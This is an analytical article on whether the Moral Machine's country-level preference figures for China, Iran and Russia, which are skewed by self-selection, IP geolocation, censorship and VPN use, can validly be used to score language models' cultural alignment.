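# Who answered the Moral Machine from China, Iran and Russia, and whether their answers can be used to score language models

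## How the Moral Machine turned visitors' choices into country profiles

The Moral Machine was a website on which visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare and whom it should kill. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) launched it in June 2016 and gathered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories over the next eighteen months. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), published in Nature, reported the results, including a separate set of preferences for each of 130 countries. Researchers have since used these country figures to study large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. They give a model similar dilemmas and measure how far its choices are from those recorded in a given country.

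Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, give a model a misalignment score for each of twenty countries, including China. The score is the distance between the model's preferences on six attributes and the human figures for that country. China is also one of five countries on which they tuned their method for lowering the score. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, apply the country figures to a robot that must choose which of two parties to help first. They compare four models with three numbers for China: 0.21 for favouring the many, 0.10 for favouring the young and 0.43 for favouring people of higher status. The largest comparison of this type, *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024), covers 19 models and draws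 on answers from over 200 countries.

Dao-Sy and colleagues note that a low score means an answer is close to what people in a country reported, not that it is more appropriate for them. Whose answers the score reflects depends on how the Moral Machine site found its visitors, how its researchers condensed millions of clicks into a few numbers, and how they assigned clicks to countries.

### The site and its dilemmas

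Awad and Dsouza, in *Inside the Moral Machine*, recall that the team intended the site only as a companion to a paper on self-driving cars published the same day, 23 June 2016. They modelled it on personality quizzes and designed it to encourage sharing. It crashed within half an hour. Later traffic came in waves, the largest in October 2016, when the site reached the front page of Reddit. Online celebrities played it on camera for their followers, and it became popular on Japanese Twitter and on the Russian-language network VK, for which the team had built its own sharing buttons. The data therefore come mostly from people who happened to see a link and felt like following it.

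A visitor saw two pictures of the same accident, one in which the car stayed on course and one in which it swerved. Each outcome killed one group of characters and spared another. A group had one to five members, drawn from twenty characters that included a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a homeless person, executives, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The visitor had no option to treat both groups alike and had to click on the outcome they found preferable before moving on to the next dilemma.

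The Moral Machine presented dilemmas in sessions of thirteen. Twelve tested six attributes, with two dilemmas for each: species (humans or pets), number, age, gender, physical fitness and social status. The thirteenth was entirely random. Every dilemma also varied which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one group sat in the car or both were on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. By the team's count, these nine attributes allow about 26 million dilemmas, excluding the random ones.

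At the end of a session, visitors got a shareable summary comparing their choices with the average of earlier players. From October 2016 the site also offered an optional survey on age, gender, income, education, politics and religion, which most visitors never filled in.

For its first months the site existed only in English. Between November 2016 and March 2017 the team added nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Awad and colleagues explain that they did this partly to reach more representative samples of people who do not speak English. By that reasoning Iran was at a disadvantage throughout, since Persian was not among the languages added. Chinese and Russian speakers who knew no English had to wait for the translations, which appeared after the wave of October 2016 had passed.

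The pictures lowered this barrier, because a visitor could play without reading much. The written description of each dilemma was hidden behind a button. Awad and colleagues found that the attributes had larger effects in dilemmas where respondents had opened the description, and they concluded that the published effects may be too small. If Persian speakers opened the English descriptions less often than Russians opened the Russian ones, Iran's figures could be closer to zero than Russia's even without any difference in moral outlook.

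### From choices to effects

To get from clicks to preferences, the team used conjoint analysis, a survey technique in which researchers vary several features of the options at random and then work out how much each feature moved people's choices. The resulting measure is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. It is the difference that one attribute makes to a group's probability of being spared, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. For age:

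AMCE(age) = P(spared, if young) − P(spared, if old)

The AMCE for age is the fraction of young groups that respondents spared in the age dilemmas minus the fraction of old groups they spared. Both fractions average over the groups' other attributes, such as whether they were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and whether they had one member or five. Some combinations came up more often than others (the team showed dilemmas without traffic signals more often than dilemmas with them), so the analysis reweights the observations to keep the frequent combinations from dominating the result. An AMCE of 0 means that the attribute made no difference on average, and an AMCE of 1 would mean that the favoured side always survived.

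The worldwide AMCE for age is 0.49, and it invites a misreading. It does not mean that 49% of choices favoured the young. Respondents always spared exactly one of the two groups, and in the age dilemmas behind the published results a younger group always faced an older one. If p is the share of choices that spared the young, the share that spared the old must therefore be 1 − p, and:

AMCE = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, so p = (1 + AMCE) / 2

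An AMCE of 0.49 gives (1 + 0.49) / 2 = 0.745, which means about 74.5% of the forced choices spared the young. The conversion also halves differences between countries, so two countries whose AMCEs are 0.10 apart differ by five percentage points in actual choices.

The conversion holds only because of how the site paired its groups. Late in the project, the team added a small number of dilemmas with the same group on both sides, such as women against women, and excluded them from the main results. Awad and colleagues expected that including such dilemmas at equal weight would halve five of the nine effects, even though nobody's moral views would have changed. An AMCE therefore depends on both the respondents and the questionnaire, which matters when a benchmark compares it with a language model's answers to differently built questions.

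In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) ran several studies with a revised format and argued that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally comes from the forced choice in trolley-style dilemmas, where one side has to die. On that view, the 74.5% accurately records what people choose when they must pick, but is a poor guide to what they would want from a car if they could also ask for equal treatment. This objection applies to every country in the data, not just China, Iran and Russia, and limits what any of the country figures can mean.

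The three numbers for China above are on a third scale, used by the Moral Machine's public results site. The site rescales each attribute so that the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the country with the strongest gets 1. Japan scores 0.00 for sparing the larger group, but Ng and Kasneci traced that zero to an AMCE of 0.374, which by the formula above means that nearly 69% of the choices recorded in Japan spared the larger group. Similarly, China's 0.10 for age places it near the bottom of the international range, but the age effect is positive in all 130 countries, so most of the choices recorded in China still spared the young.

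### What random assignment covers

The site assigned its dilemmas at random, so people who are fond of children did not see more children than other people did. When visitors spared young groups more often than old ones, the cause must therefore be the groups' age and not which visitors happened to see them. To test two assumptions that the method needs, Awad and colleagues computed the effects separately for each of the thirteen positions in a session and for the left and right sides of the screen. They found only small differences. The estimates are also very precise because they draw on millions of decisions, and the standard error on the worldwide age effect is 0.0008.

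These results describe the people who answered. The Moral Machine assigned dilemmas to visitors at random, but this had no influence on who visited. The team's statistical framework assumes that respondents are a random sample from some population, and the Moral Machine's respondents were not.

In a probability sample, researchers select people by chance from a known population, such as all adults in Russia, so that every member has a known, non-zero chance of being selected. Those known chances allow them to generalise from the sample to the population and to state a margin of error. A self-selected sample consists of the people who chose to take part. Their chances of taking part are unknown, and for some groups may be close to zero. Rahwan (2018) describes the Moral Machine's sample as "self-selected" in *Reporting Summary*, the checklist that accompanied the Nature article.

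An invented example shows how much this can matter. If 5% of a country's adults would play such a quiz, and they would spare the young in 75% of their choices while the other 95% would do so in 55%, the site's AMCE would be 0.50. The figure for the whole country would be 0.12, because only 56% of all choices would favour the young. Even a million players of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.50 more precise, without bringing it closer to 0.12.

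Reweighting can partly correct for an unrepresentative sample. If too many respondents are young men, the analyst can count women and older people more heavily until the mix matches the census, a procedure known as post-stratification. Awad and colleagues did this only for the United States and found that most effects barely changed. They say the method makes a strong assumption, that the women who took the test resemble the women who did not, and likewise for every other group. They also note that it would have to be repeated for each of the other 129 countries.

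Awad and colleagues accepted a self-selected sample because recruiting nationally representative samples in so many countries would have been extremely hard, and putting a nine-attribute design to each of them nearly impossible. They defend the data partly on the grounds that the country results are consistent with older maps of cultural similarity. They also argue that their respondents are probably close to the internet-connected, technology-minded public that will buy driverless cars first, but they warn policymakers not to take the results as the final word on what societies want. It is reasonable to consult that public in a debate about driverless cars, but labelling the same answers "China" in a benchmark implies that they represent the country as a whole, which Awad and colleagues did not claim.

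### From an internet address to a country

The optional survey, as Awad and colleagues describe it, had no question about nationality or country of residence. The team instead used IP geolocation, which infers roughly where a connection comes from using its internet address, or IP address. They treated the country identified this way as the visitor's country of residence at the time.

In most countries, most people's internet addresses place them in their home country. But the answers of a Chinese student in Boston count as American, and those of a German on a business trip to Moscow count as Russian. A virtual private network (VPN) can also put visitors in the wrong country, because it routes their connection through a server elsewhere and they appear to be where the server is. Someone in Tehran who reached the site through a server in Amsterdam was recorded as a resident of the Netherlands,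 and the address alone would not reveal the mistake. How often this happened matters more for countries whose governments block websites than for others.

Once every decision had been assigned to a country, the team computed the nine AMCEs again within each country. Researchers in this field use those nine values as the country's profile. About 2.3 million users made 39.61 million decisions, an average of around seventeen each, which is more than one full session. Visitors could play as often as they liked, so someone who played ten sessions counts ten times as much as someone who played one. Awad and colleagues checked whether this matters by keeping only each user's first completed session, and the worldwide effects stayed much the same. That is reassuring for the worldwide results but less so for a small country, where a few frequent players could account for a noticeable share of the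 decisions.

Finally, the team kept only countries with at least 100 respondents, a threshold that Rahwan describes as a rule of thumb, which reduced the 233 countries and territories to 130. The remaining samples range from 101 respondents to 448,125. If each respondent completed one session, the smallest sample would supply about 200 decisions on age and the largest about 900,000, but each is reduced to a single number in the same column.

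Small places can then have a surprisingly large effect on every other place's score. Ng and Kasneci found that the two highest age effects in the public file are for Guernsey and Réunion. Removing both lowers the top of the range from 0.642 to 0.585 and changes the 0-to-1 scores of the four countries they studied by up to 0.12. The results site does not list its exclusions, so Ng and Kasneci had to infer that it appears to leave out the two territories.

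China, Iran and Russia all met the threshold. Each has its own nine numbers and was included in the analysis that sorted the 130 countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters.

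## What the site's own records say about its respondents

A country needed only 100 respondents to get a profile, so China, Iran and Russia could have qualified with very different numbers and kinds of people. The evidence about who responded is strongest for Russia and weakest for Iran. It consists of the team's recollections of how visitors came to the site, a few published counts and an optional survey.

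### How people arrived

Apart from Japanese Twitter and VK, the channels that Awad and Dsouza remember were mostly in English: Reddit, YouTubers such as Jacksepticeye, and international news outlets. Some bursts of traffic also followed reports in specialist national publications. *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) also links the site's spread to media coverage. Awad and Dsouza give no visitor numbers for any channel, but they recall that much of the traffic came from people using the nine translated versions.

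Russia is the only one of the three countries with a documented recruitment channel in its national language. A visitor could finish a session in Russian and share the result with friends on VK. This kind of recruitment reaches well beyond people who read English, but it spreads through friends, who tend to be similar in age, schooling and interests. VK also has users outside Russia, and a Russian speaker in Kazakhstan who followed a friend's link was counted under Kazakhstan. Russia's figures also include anyone there who came from Reddit or YouTube before the Russian translation existed. Its profile therefore probably mixes an earlier, English-reading group with a later one from VK, in unknown proportions.

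The site was translated into Chinese, but Awad and Dsouza mention no Chinese network on which it became popular. The Chinese and Iranian governments both blocked YouTube and Twitter. Links may well have circulated on Chinese networks without the team noticing. The Chinese version also served readers in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore, so even heavy use of it would not prove that many people in mainland China took part. Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao have separate profiles in the data, and their residents' answers do not count towards China's.

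Iran had neither a translation nor a named channel. Iranians had to find the site through foreign-language media or an acquaintance, then play it in a foreign language or from the pictures alone. Those who did were probably younger, better educated and more internationally connected than most Iranians, but this is inferred from how they could have found the site. The team did not measure it.

### How many people answered in each country

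A search of the Nature article, its supplement and later papers that reuse the data found no count of respondents for China, Iran or Russia. Awad and colleagues give only the sizes of the smallest and largest national samples. The results site has a chart for each of 117 ranked countries, but the charts that Ng and Kasneci describe show the strength of preferences, not the number of respondents.

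The worldwide total varies between publications. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) reports more than 30 million responses from more than 3 million unique respondents as of October 2017. Rahwan reports 39.6 million responses from 2.3 million users by 20 December 2017. The later total has more responses from fewer people, so the researchers must have counted or filtered respondents differently. The same ambiguity would affect a count for any single country.

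Two sources give good indirect evidence that Russia's sample was large. In the supplement, Awad and colleagues list Russia with the United States, Canada, Germany and France as examples of countries with more representation than others. In *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), Kim, Kwon and colleagues instructed language models to answer as people from the ten countries with the most participants in the Western cluster and the ten with the most in the Eastern cluster. Russia is on the Western list and China is on the Eastern one.

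Iran also belongs to the Eastern cluster but is not on the list, so it had fewer participants than Hong Kong or the United Arab Emirates, each with roughly a tenth of Iran's population. If the largest national sample had 448,125 of the 2.3 million users, about 1.85 million remain for all other countries. At least nine of those countries had as many respondents as Iran or more, so Iran could have had at most about 185,000. The lower limit is 101. Iran's nine numbers would have negligible sampling error near the top of that range but would be very unreliable near the bottom.

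Researchers could count the people who answered from each country, because the public responses can be grouped by country code. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) groups them this way to model each country's preferences. The data are on the Open Science Framework, a public repository, and the licence quoted in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* allows their use for follow-up research. Anyone who scores a model against answers from Iran could therefore state how many people gave those answers.

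Country sample sizes also affect the worldwide figures, which some studies compare language models with. Russia supplied many respondents, so their choices strongly influence the global averages. Awad and colleagues considered weighting every country equally, which would make Luxembourg count as much as a populous country, and weighting by population, which would give China, India, Russia and the United States a large influence. They considered all the options defensible and open to criticism, and left the proportions unchanged.

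### Who filled in the survey

The only record of respondents' age, sex and education is the optional survey, and publications differ on how many people completed it:

| Source | People counted | Who they are | Share of 2.3 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahwan | 586,000 | Users aged 15 to 75 with demographic information | 25% |
| Awad and colleagues | 492,921 | Users who completed the survey | 21% |
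| Kim and colleagues | 463,675 | Users in the survey data they reanalysed | 20% |

The counts probably differ because of different rules for handling incomplete answers. Whichever count is right, at least three quarters of the users have no demographic record.

Of the 586,000 people in Rahwan's count, 27% were women and 2% chose "others", which leaves about 71% men. In the supplement, Awad and colleagues report that 70% of "participants" were men and 28% were women. Since the site learned people's sex only from the survey, these percentages must also refer to survey-takers, not all 2.3 million users. Awad and colleagues add that most were in their twenties and thirties and had been to college.

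The respondents were even younger than that description suggests. Kim and colleagues found that most survey-takers were under 30. They defined "younger" and "older" groups from the distribution of respondents' ages, and the older group starts at 32. If they followed the original analysis, which used the youngest and oldest quarters, about three quarters of the survey-takers were under 32. They also report a good spread across education levels, which is hard to reconcile with the team's description of a mostly college-educated sample. Most people declared low incomes, as one would expect if many were students, though the printed threshold ("5000 thousand dollars") must be a mistake.

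The survey may have missed the site's busiest period. Awad and colleagues added it four months after the site launched on 23 June 2016, probably in late October, and the largest spike in visitors, from Reddit, came early that month. If those dates are right, the data include millions of decisions by those visitors but hardly any information about who they were.

No breakdown by age, sex or education turned up for China, Iran or Russia either. The worldwide percentages mainly describe the countries with the most survey-takers, and Iran can't have contributed much to them. Visitors in Iran could judge the accidents from the pictures, but they had to read one of the site's ten languages to answer the survey's questions about income and religion. So Iranians who completed the survey were probably an even narrower group than Iranians who played.

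A surplus of young men distorts the results only if young men choose differently from other people. Awad and colleagues tested whether choices varied with age, sex, education, income, politics or religion, and found that none of the six changed any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1. No group reversed a preference. Men, for example, favoured sparing women, but less strongly than women did.

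A short calculation shows why the imbalance between the sexes may do limited damage. Let m be the effect of an attribute among men and f the effect among women. With 71% men and, ignoring the small "others" group, 29% women:

effect in the sample = 0.71m + 0.29f

effect with equal numbers = 0.50m + 0.50f

difference = 0.21 × (f − m)

If the effect were 0.10 larger among women than among men, balancing the sexes would raise the overall figure by 0.021, or about one percentage point in actual choices. This suggests that the mix of men and women among respondents has little effect on the overall figure, but people who never visited the site might have answered differently.

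### The American reweighting

Awad and colleagues used post-stratification to make a fuller correction for the United States. They included only American respondents who had taken the survey, and excluded anyone outside the ages of 15 to 75 or who gave their education as "vocational training" or "others". They compared this sample with 15 million records from the 2012 to 2016 American Community Survey, a large government survey.

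They then sorted both sets of people into 300 cells by six age bands, two sexes, five income levels and five levels of education. Every cell contained people from the census, but 20 contained no Moral Machine respondents. The team dropped those 20 cells, which held less than 4% of the people in the census data.

Each respondent in the remaining cells received a weight:

weight = cell's share of the census data / cell's share of the Moral Machine data

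If young men with a certain income and education made up 6% of the players but 1% of the population, each would get a weight of one sixth. If a group of older women made up 0.05% of the players and 1% of the population, each would get a weight of 20. The team recomputed the nine effects with weights calculated this way and compared them with the unweighted ones.

Only the preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers changed noticeably. The five strongest effects kept their order and changed little. The surplus of young men therefore does not seem to drive the main results for American respondents.

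The American test is less independent than it looks, because reweighting can change an average only if the groups differ. The team had already found that preferences varied little with age, sex, income and education, so correcting for those four characteristics was unlikely to move the results much. The test largely confirms that finding. Post-stratification also relies on the strong assumption that respondents have the same preferences as non-respondents with the same characteristics. A retired woman who plays an online quiz about self-driving car crashes may differ from her neighbours in ways that her age, income and schooling do not capture.

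The United States sample was also unusually easy to correct among those of the 130 countries. The site was in English from the start, the country was among the best represented, and detailed census data were available. Even so, one cell in fifteen stayed empty. If a country had 5,000 respondents and a fifth of them took the survey, 300 cells would average just over three people each, and a single person could stand in for a large part of the population.

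More data would not solve the problem for Iran, because the four characteristics do not include whether someone reads English, lives in a city, follows foreign media or can get around a blocked website. An analyst could match Iranian respondents perfectly to the census on age, sex, income and education and still have a sample made up almost entirely of people who read English. The problem is probably smaller for Russia, which has its own translation and a popular domestic network. China is somewhere between the two, but it is hard to say where because no Chinese channel is named.

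### The early-adopter defence

Awad and colleagues chose not to reweight their main results. They treat the respondents as representative of a "population of interest", the technology-minded public that they expect to buy driverless cars first and to have already formed an opinion about them. They also say that their sample covers a broad range of people and is less biased than much of the data used in psychology and behavioural economics.

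The comparison with other research is fair, but the rest of the defence is hard to test because there is no census of technology enthusiasts to check the sample against. Awad and colleagues concede that their position implies a population of interest that is 28% female, and that this is hard to validate. The argument also depends on the subject being driverless cars, so it may not carry over to language models.

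In George Mason University's *When it comes to driverless cars, internet survey shouldn't influence policy*, Jesse Kirkpatrick, a professor who works on philosophy and public policy, objects that the results leave out people without internet access. He also questions how seriously visitors took their choices, and concludes that policymakers and designers should not rely on the study. The early-adopter defence answers the first objection only if the results are no longer claimed to represent whole countries. It doesn't address the second, since early adopters can also click carelessly.

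Geography adds to the first objection. The team published a map with a point for every location from which at least one visitor had made a decision. Awad and Dsouza were struck by how closely it resembled satellite pictures of the world's lights at night. PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* drew attention to the dark areas, which include large parts of Africa, South America, Asia and the Middle East. Because a single visitor was enough to produce a point, the map exaggerates how evenly people took part. A country's profile is also labelled with the name of the whole country, even if its respondents were concentrated in a few cities.

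Awad and colleagues had already warned that the data are not the final word. In 2020 they went further and wrote that the responses were not enough on their own to guide the programming of vehicles, because the site had restricted the answers people could give. They want experts, informed by what citizens think, to settle the ethical trade-offs.

Yet in the same 2020 article, Awad and colleagues use respondents' answers by country to suggest that the public in the Netherlands and Singapore would widely accept a rule favouring law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers, but that the rule might cause anger in the United States, Sweden and the United Kingdom. This forecast assumes that respondents resemble the general public of each country, or at least differ from it in the same way everywhere, and the early-adopter defence supports neither assumption.

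The team's own analysis gives a reason to doubt the second one. Respondents in countries with greater income inequality more strongly preferred to spare people of high status. Awad and colleagues suggest that this may be because high-status people are overrepresented in the sample, especially in unequal countries. If they are right, differences between countries partly reflect which social groups found the site in each. If the quiz reached mostly students in Russia and mostly engineers in Iran, for example, comparing the two profiles would mix nationality with occupation, and the worldwide demographic figures could not be used to separate them.

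## How blocking and VPNs affected who took part and where they were counted

Website blocking could distort a country's Moral Machine sample by keeping some people from seeing a link to the site and by causing others, who used a VPN to get around the block, to be counted in another country. The Chinese and Iranian governments blocked many foreign websites throughout the collection period, from June 2016 to December 2017. The Russian government blocked far fewer, and did not block the platforms that Awad and Dsouza name as sources of visitors.

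### China

China had 731 million internet users in January 2017, according to *China*, a country report by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and internet freedom. That was a little over half the population. By the end of the year there were more than 750 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Internet Freedom in China* (2018). Almost three quarters of users lived in cities, and the share of people online ranged from 77.8% in Beijing to 39.9% in the southwestern province of Yunnan. Only 52% of users were men, so if men outnumber women in China's Moral Machine sample as heavily as they do worldwide, unequal access to the internet can't be the main reason for the imbalance.

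While the Moral Machine was collecting answers, China blocked more of the world's 1,000 most visited websites, from 138 in mid-2016 to 171 in 2017, according to counts that Freedom House cites from GreatFire, a group that monitors Chinese censorship. The blocked sites included YouTube, Google and Facebook, so people in China needed a VPN to watch a YouTuber play the quiz. It is unclear whether they could open Reddit when the Moral Machine was on its front page, because Freedom House does not include Reddit in its examples of blocked sites and no measurement of Reddit from October 2016 was found.

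They also had to be able to open the Moral Machine itself. The site was on MIT's domain, and China's filtering system, the Great Firewall, can block one part of a university's domain while leaving the rest open. Citizen Lab's *GFWatch* (2021) reports tests of an average of 411 million domain names a day between April and December 2020. The researchers could run these tests from outside China because the firewall reacts to requests for censored names travelling in either direction. They found it censored the site of Scratch, MIT's programming language for children, but not MIT's main address.

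GreatFire's *mit.edu* shows how narrow such blocks can be. It lists 79 addresses within MIT's domain, with results up to July 2026. Fifteen are blocked, and thirteen of those belong to Scratch. Another is a search for Human Rights Watch on an MIT server that stores encryption keys, but the server's front page loads normally. Of the other 64, 46 load normally, 12 fail some of the time and 6 have no conclusive result.

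The Moral Machine is not on the list. Some other parts of MIT's domain did face interference during the collection period. GreatFire's *Can you open thecenter.mit.edu from mainland China?* dates interference with one of them to March 2014, and its *Can you open ocw.mit.edu/index.htm from mainland China?* dates interference with a page of MIT's free course materials to 2017. Neither record shows whether the Moral Machine was blocked, because the firewall treats each address separately. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), whose volunteers run software that tests which websites open, has measurements from China going back to 2014, but a search found none of the Moral Machine.

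China has a profile, which is the best evidence that the site opened there. Answers sent through a foreign VPN server do not count towards that profile, so at least 100 people, and probably many more, must have reached the site over an ordinary connection. A complete block lasting eighteen months would have prevented this.

A partial block would not have affected all visitors equally. Freedom House reports that Chinese internet providers install filters differently and that the effects vary by region and over time. The authorities also slow some foreign sites without blocking them. A visitor who waited half a minute for each picture might have given up before the thirteenth dilemma, so the recorded sample may over-represent people with good connections or more patience.

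### Iran

Iran blocked more of the channels through which the Moral Machine is known to have spread. OONI's *Internet Censorship in Iran* analyses thousands of measurements from 60 Iranian networks between September 2014 and September 2017, which covers most of the Moral Machine's collection period. The measurements confirmed blocks on 886 domains, including Reddit, YouTube, Twitter and Facebook. The Moral Machine's largest wave of visitors, in October 2016, came from one of these platforms, which Iranians could not normally open.

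OONI found that many sites switched between blocked and open over the three years, possibly because the authorities wanted to make the censorship less obvious. So a link on Reddit may have worked for some people in Iran on some days.

Telegram and Instagram were mostly open in Iran. Freedom House's *Iran* reports about 40 million monthly users of the messaging app Telegram in 2016–17 and describes Instagram as generally accessible. OONI lists Instagram's web address among the blocked domains, but 46% of respondents in one survey it cites used Instagram daily, so any block must have been partial or easy to avoid. Links to the Moral Machine could have circulated on either platform. Awad and Dsouza mention neither platform, but they may not have noticed a modest number of visitors from Iran.

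About 53% of Iranians were online in March 2017, almost the same share as in China. Freedom House's report for the following year gives 60.4%. In 2017 the government ordered internet providers to halve the price of visiting 500 approved domestic websites, which made foreign ones relatively expensive. By May most fixed-line providers had complied, but only one mobile provider had. A Moral Machine session uses little data, so the price probably deterred few people who already had the link. But the discount gave Iranians a reason to spend more of their time on domestic sites, where they were less likely to come across the Moral Machine.

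No test of the Moral Machine's web address from inside Iran turned up either. Besides their government's filters, Iranians faced blocking by foreign companies. OONI found that some, such as the security firm Norton, refused connections from Iranian IP addresses to comply with American export rules. Google did the same for websites on one of its hosting services. If the Moral Machine had depended on such a service, Iranians could have reached the site only through a VPN, and they would not appear in Iran's figures. Since Iran passed the threshold of 100 respondents, at least some visitors reached the site without a VPN.

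The worst disruption in Iran came too late to affect the published answers, which end in December 2017. Freedom House reports that in January 2018, during large antigovernment protests, the authorities slowed connections and at times completely cut off access to servers outside the country.

### Russia

No country report or network measurements comparable to those for China and Iran turned up for Russia. About three quarters of Russians were online, a much larger share than in China or Iran, and they could open Reddit, YouTube and Twitter without a VPN. The Moral Machine almost certainly opened normally in Russia, since it became popular on VK, the domestic social network, and Russia was among the best-represented countries.

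The Russian government was still tightening its control of the internet. Freedom House's *Manipulating Social Media to Undermine Democracy* (2017) mentions that nearly 1,000 people protested against online surveillance and restrictions in Moscow on 26 August 2017. But Russians did not need a VPN to take a quiz on an American university's website. Those who used VPNs probably did so for other reasons, such as privacy or access to a banned site, and the Russian sample would have lost only those whose VPN was on when they visited the Moral Machine.

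### Who used VPNs

An experiment in Beijing that overlapped with the collection period provides the best evidence on how people with uncensored internet access differed from others in China. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) studied whether free access to the uncensored internet changes what people read and believe. *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a summary from Stanford University's research centre SCCEI, describes the design. Between 2015 and 2017, the researchers randomly assigned 1,400 university students either to a control group, whose internet stayed censored, or to a group with uncensored access. To encourage use, they also paid some of the students with access US$2.50 for each quiz that required a visit to the Chinese edition of the New York Times.

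Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information, but paid encouragement did, and the habit continued after the payments stopped. Once the four months of encouragement ended, the encouraged students spent 3.4 more minutes a week on major foreign news sites than students who had only been given access, according to Lantern's digest of the study. Lantern develops software for getting around censorship. By the end of the experiment, 23% of the students who were new to uncensored access were paying US$4.50 a month to keep it.

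So even among university students in the capital who had tried uncensored access for free, most did not think it was worth paying for. People who paid for a VPN were a minority even in this group, which resembled the Moral Machine's young, educated respondents, so a sample that loses them is missing an unusual set of people.

Access could also change people's views, if they used it. The median student with access and encouragement moved from the 47th to the 56th percentile across the outcomes that Chen and Yang measured, as Lantern reports. These students became more pessimistic about China's economic growth, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan graduate study abroad. Chen and Yang assigned access and encouragement at random, so they could attribute the changes to the experiment rather than to the sort of student who seeks out foreign news. The study gives good reason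 to expect VPN users to differ from other people in politics and outlook. But none of these outcomes is close to a choice between a child and an elderly man, so the study gives no way to tell whether VPN users would spare the young more often or less often.

Chen and Yang also found that students passed on only a small amount of what they learned. If links to the Moral Machine spread in the same way, few people without a VPN would have heard about the site from people with one. But a quiz about cars is much safer to share than political news, so people may have shared it more widely.

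The evidence from Iran is indirect. OONI cites a survey of 3,707 Iranians by the technology website TechRasa in which 20% had a Facebook account, even though the government blocked Facebook. Some of those accounts may have been dormant. In another survey, which the anti-censorship group ASL19 ran in December 2016 with 3,147 participants, almost 6% used Facebook daily and more than 8% used Twitter. People in Iran needed some way around the blocking to use either site. But men made up 76% of TechRasa's sample and 86% of ASL19's, so neither survey is a good guide to Iranians in general. Both evidently had much the same recruitment problem as the Moral Machine.

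No survey of VPN use in Russia during the collection period turned up.

### Why VPN users tend to be missing from their own country

China and Iran blocked several of the platforms on which the Moral Machine spread, but their samples probably consist mostly of people who didn't use a VPN, because the team assigned countries by internet address. Someone in Shanghai who watched a YouTube video through a server in Los Angeles and then clicked on the link below it counts as American. In their supplement, Awad and colleagues describe no check for VPNs or similar services and no attempt to reassign such answers to the right country.

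A country's figures miss answers given through a foreign server, but they can still include people who own a VPN. Many people turn their VPN on only when they need it, and some VPN software sends only the traffic for blocked sites abroad. If the Moral Machine opened normally in China, a VPN owner who got the link from a friend on WeChat, the country's main messaging app, could have played from a Chinese address. Someone who came from YouTube already had the VPN running, so their answers may have been counted in another country. China's figures therefore probably underrepresent people who found the site on foreign platforms, compared with those who heard about it on Chinese ones.

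The same reasoning applies to Iran, except that some Iranians had a reason to switch their VPN off whenever possible. According to Freedom House, one of the two largest mobile operators refused the discount on domestic websites to customers who used a VPN, even when they visited those sites. Anyone who switched the VPN off before opening the Moral Machine would appear correctly under Iran.

The mix of participants from China may have changed during the collection period. In January 2017 the government began a fourteen-month campaign against unlicensed VPN services, around the time the team was adding translations to the site. Before then, many Chinese visitors probably knew English and found the site through foreign platforms. Later visitors could answer in Chinese but had more trouble using a VPN. China's profile combines both periods, and nobody has published how many answers came from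 each.

To illustrate how much the loss could matter, suppose that half of a country's would-be respondents use VPNs and that all their answers pass through foreign servers. Suppose also that the effect of age is 0.45 among VPN users and 0.35 among everyone else.

effect among all would-be respondents = 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.40

effect recorded for the country = 0.35

The recorded figure is 0.05 too low. In terms of actual choices, the country appears to spare the young 67.5% of the time, when the correct figure for these respondents is 70%. The general rule, when every VPN user's answers go abroad, is:

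error = −(share who use VPNs) × (effect among VPN users − effect among others)

The error is zero if VPN users make the same choices as everyone else, however many of them are missing from the country's data. It also shrinks if some of their answers are counted in the country. If 60% of the VPN users' answers came from foreign addresses and 40% from domestic ones, the country's recorded figure would be (0.50 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.45) / 0.70, or about 0.379, and the error would be 0.021.

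VPN users could have been half of the people who might have come across the site, even if they were a much smaller share of the population. Freedom House cites a 2014 report by the market-research firm GlobalWebIndex on 90 million VPN users in China who had visited restricted social networks. That would be about 12% of the 731 million people online there in January 2017, although the two figures are more than two years apart. If VPN users were seven times as likely as other people online to see a link to the Moral Machine, a factor invented for this example, they would make up (0.12 × 7) / (0.12 × 7 + 0.88), or about 49%, of those who saw one. The true factor is unknown.

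### What happens to the countries that receive the answers

The misplaced answers also affect the figures for the place where the server is. To continue the invented example, suppose that residents of that place have an age effect of 0.60, and that 5% of the answers logged there come from VPN users whose effect is 0.45.

effect recorded for the host = 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 0.5925

The host country's figure falls by 0.0075, which is less than half a percentage point in actual choices. The figure for the country that lost those respondents is off by 0.05, nearly seven times as much. With these numbers, the answers missing from China or Iran are a bigger concern than the ones wrongly counted in the United States.

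Answers misplaced by VPNs can distort a country or territory's figure more when it has few local answers. If the misplaced answers differ from the local ones by 0.15, adding 1,000 of them to 900,000 local answers makes them about 0.1% of the total and moves the figure by less than 0.0002. Adding them to only 2,000 local answers makes them a third of the total and moves it by 0.05. Hong Kong and Singapore are popular locations for VPN servers, and both have far fewer residents than mainland China has VPN users, so some of the choices in their profiles may well come from the mainland.

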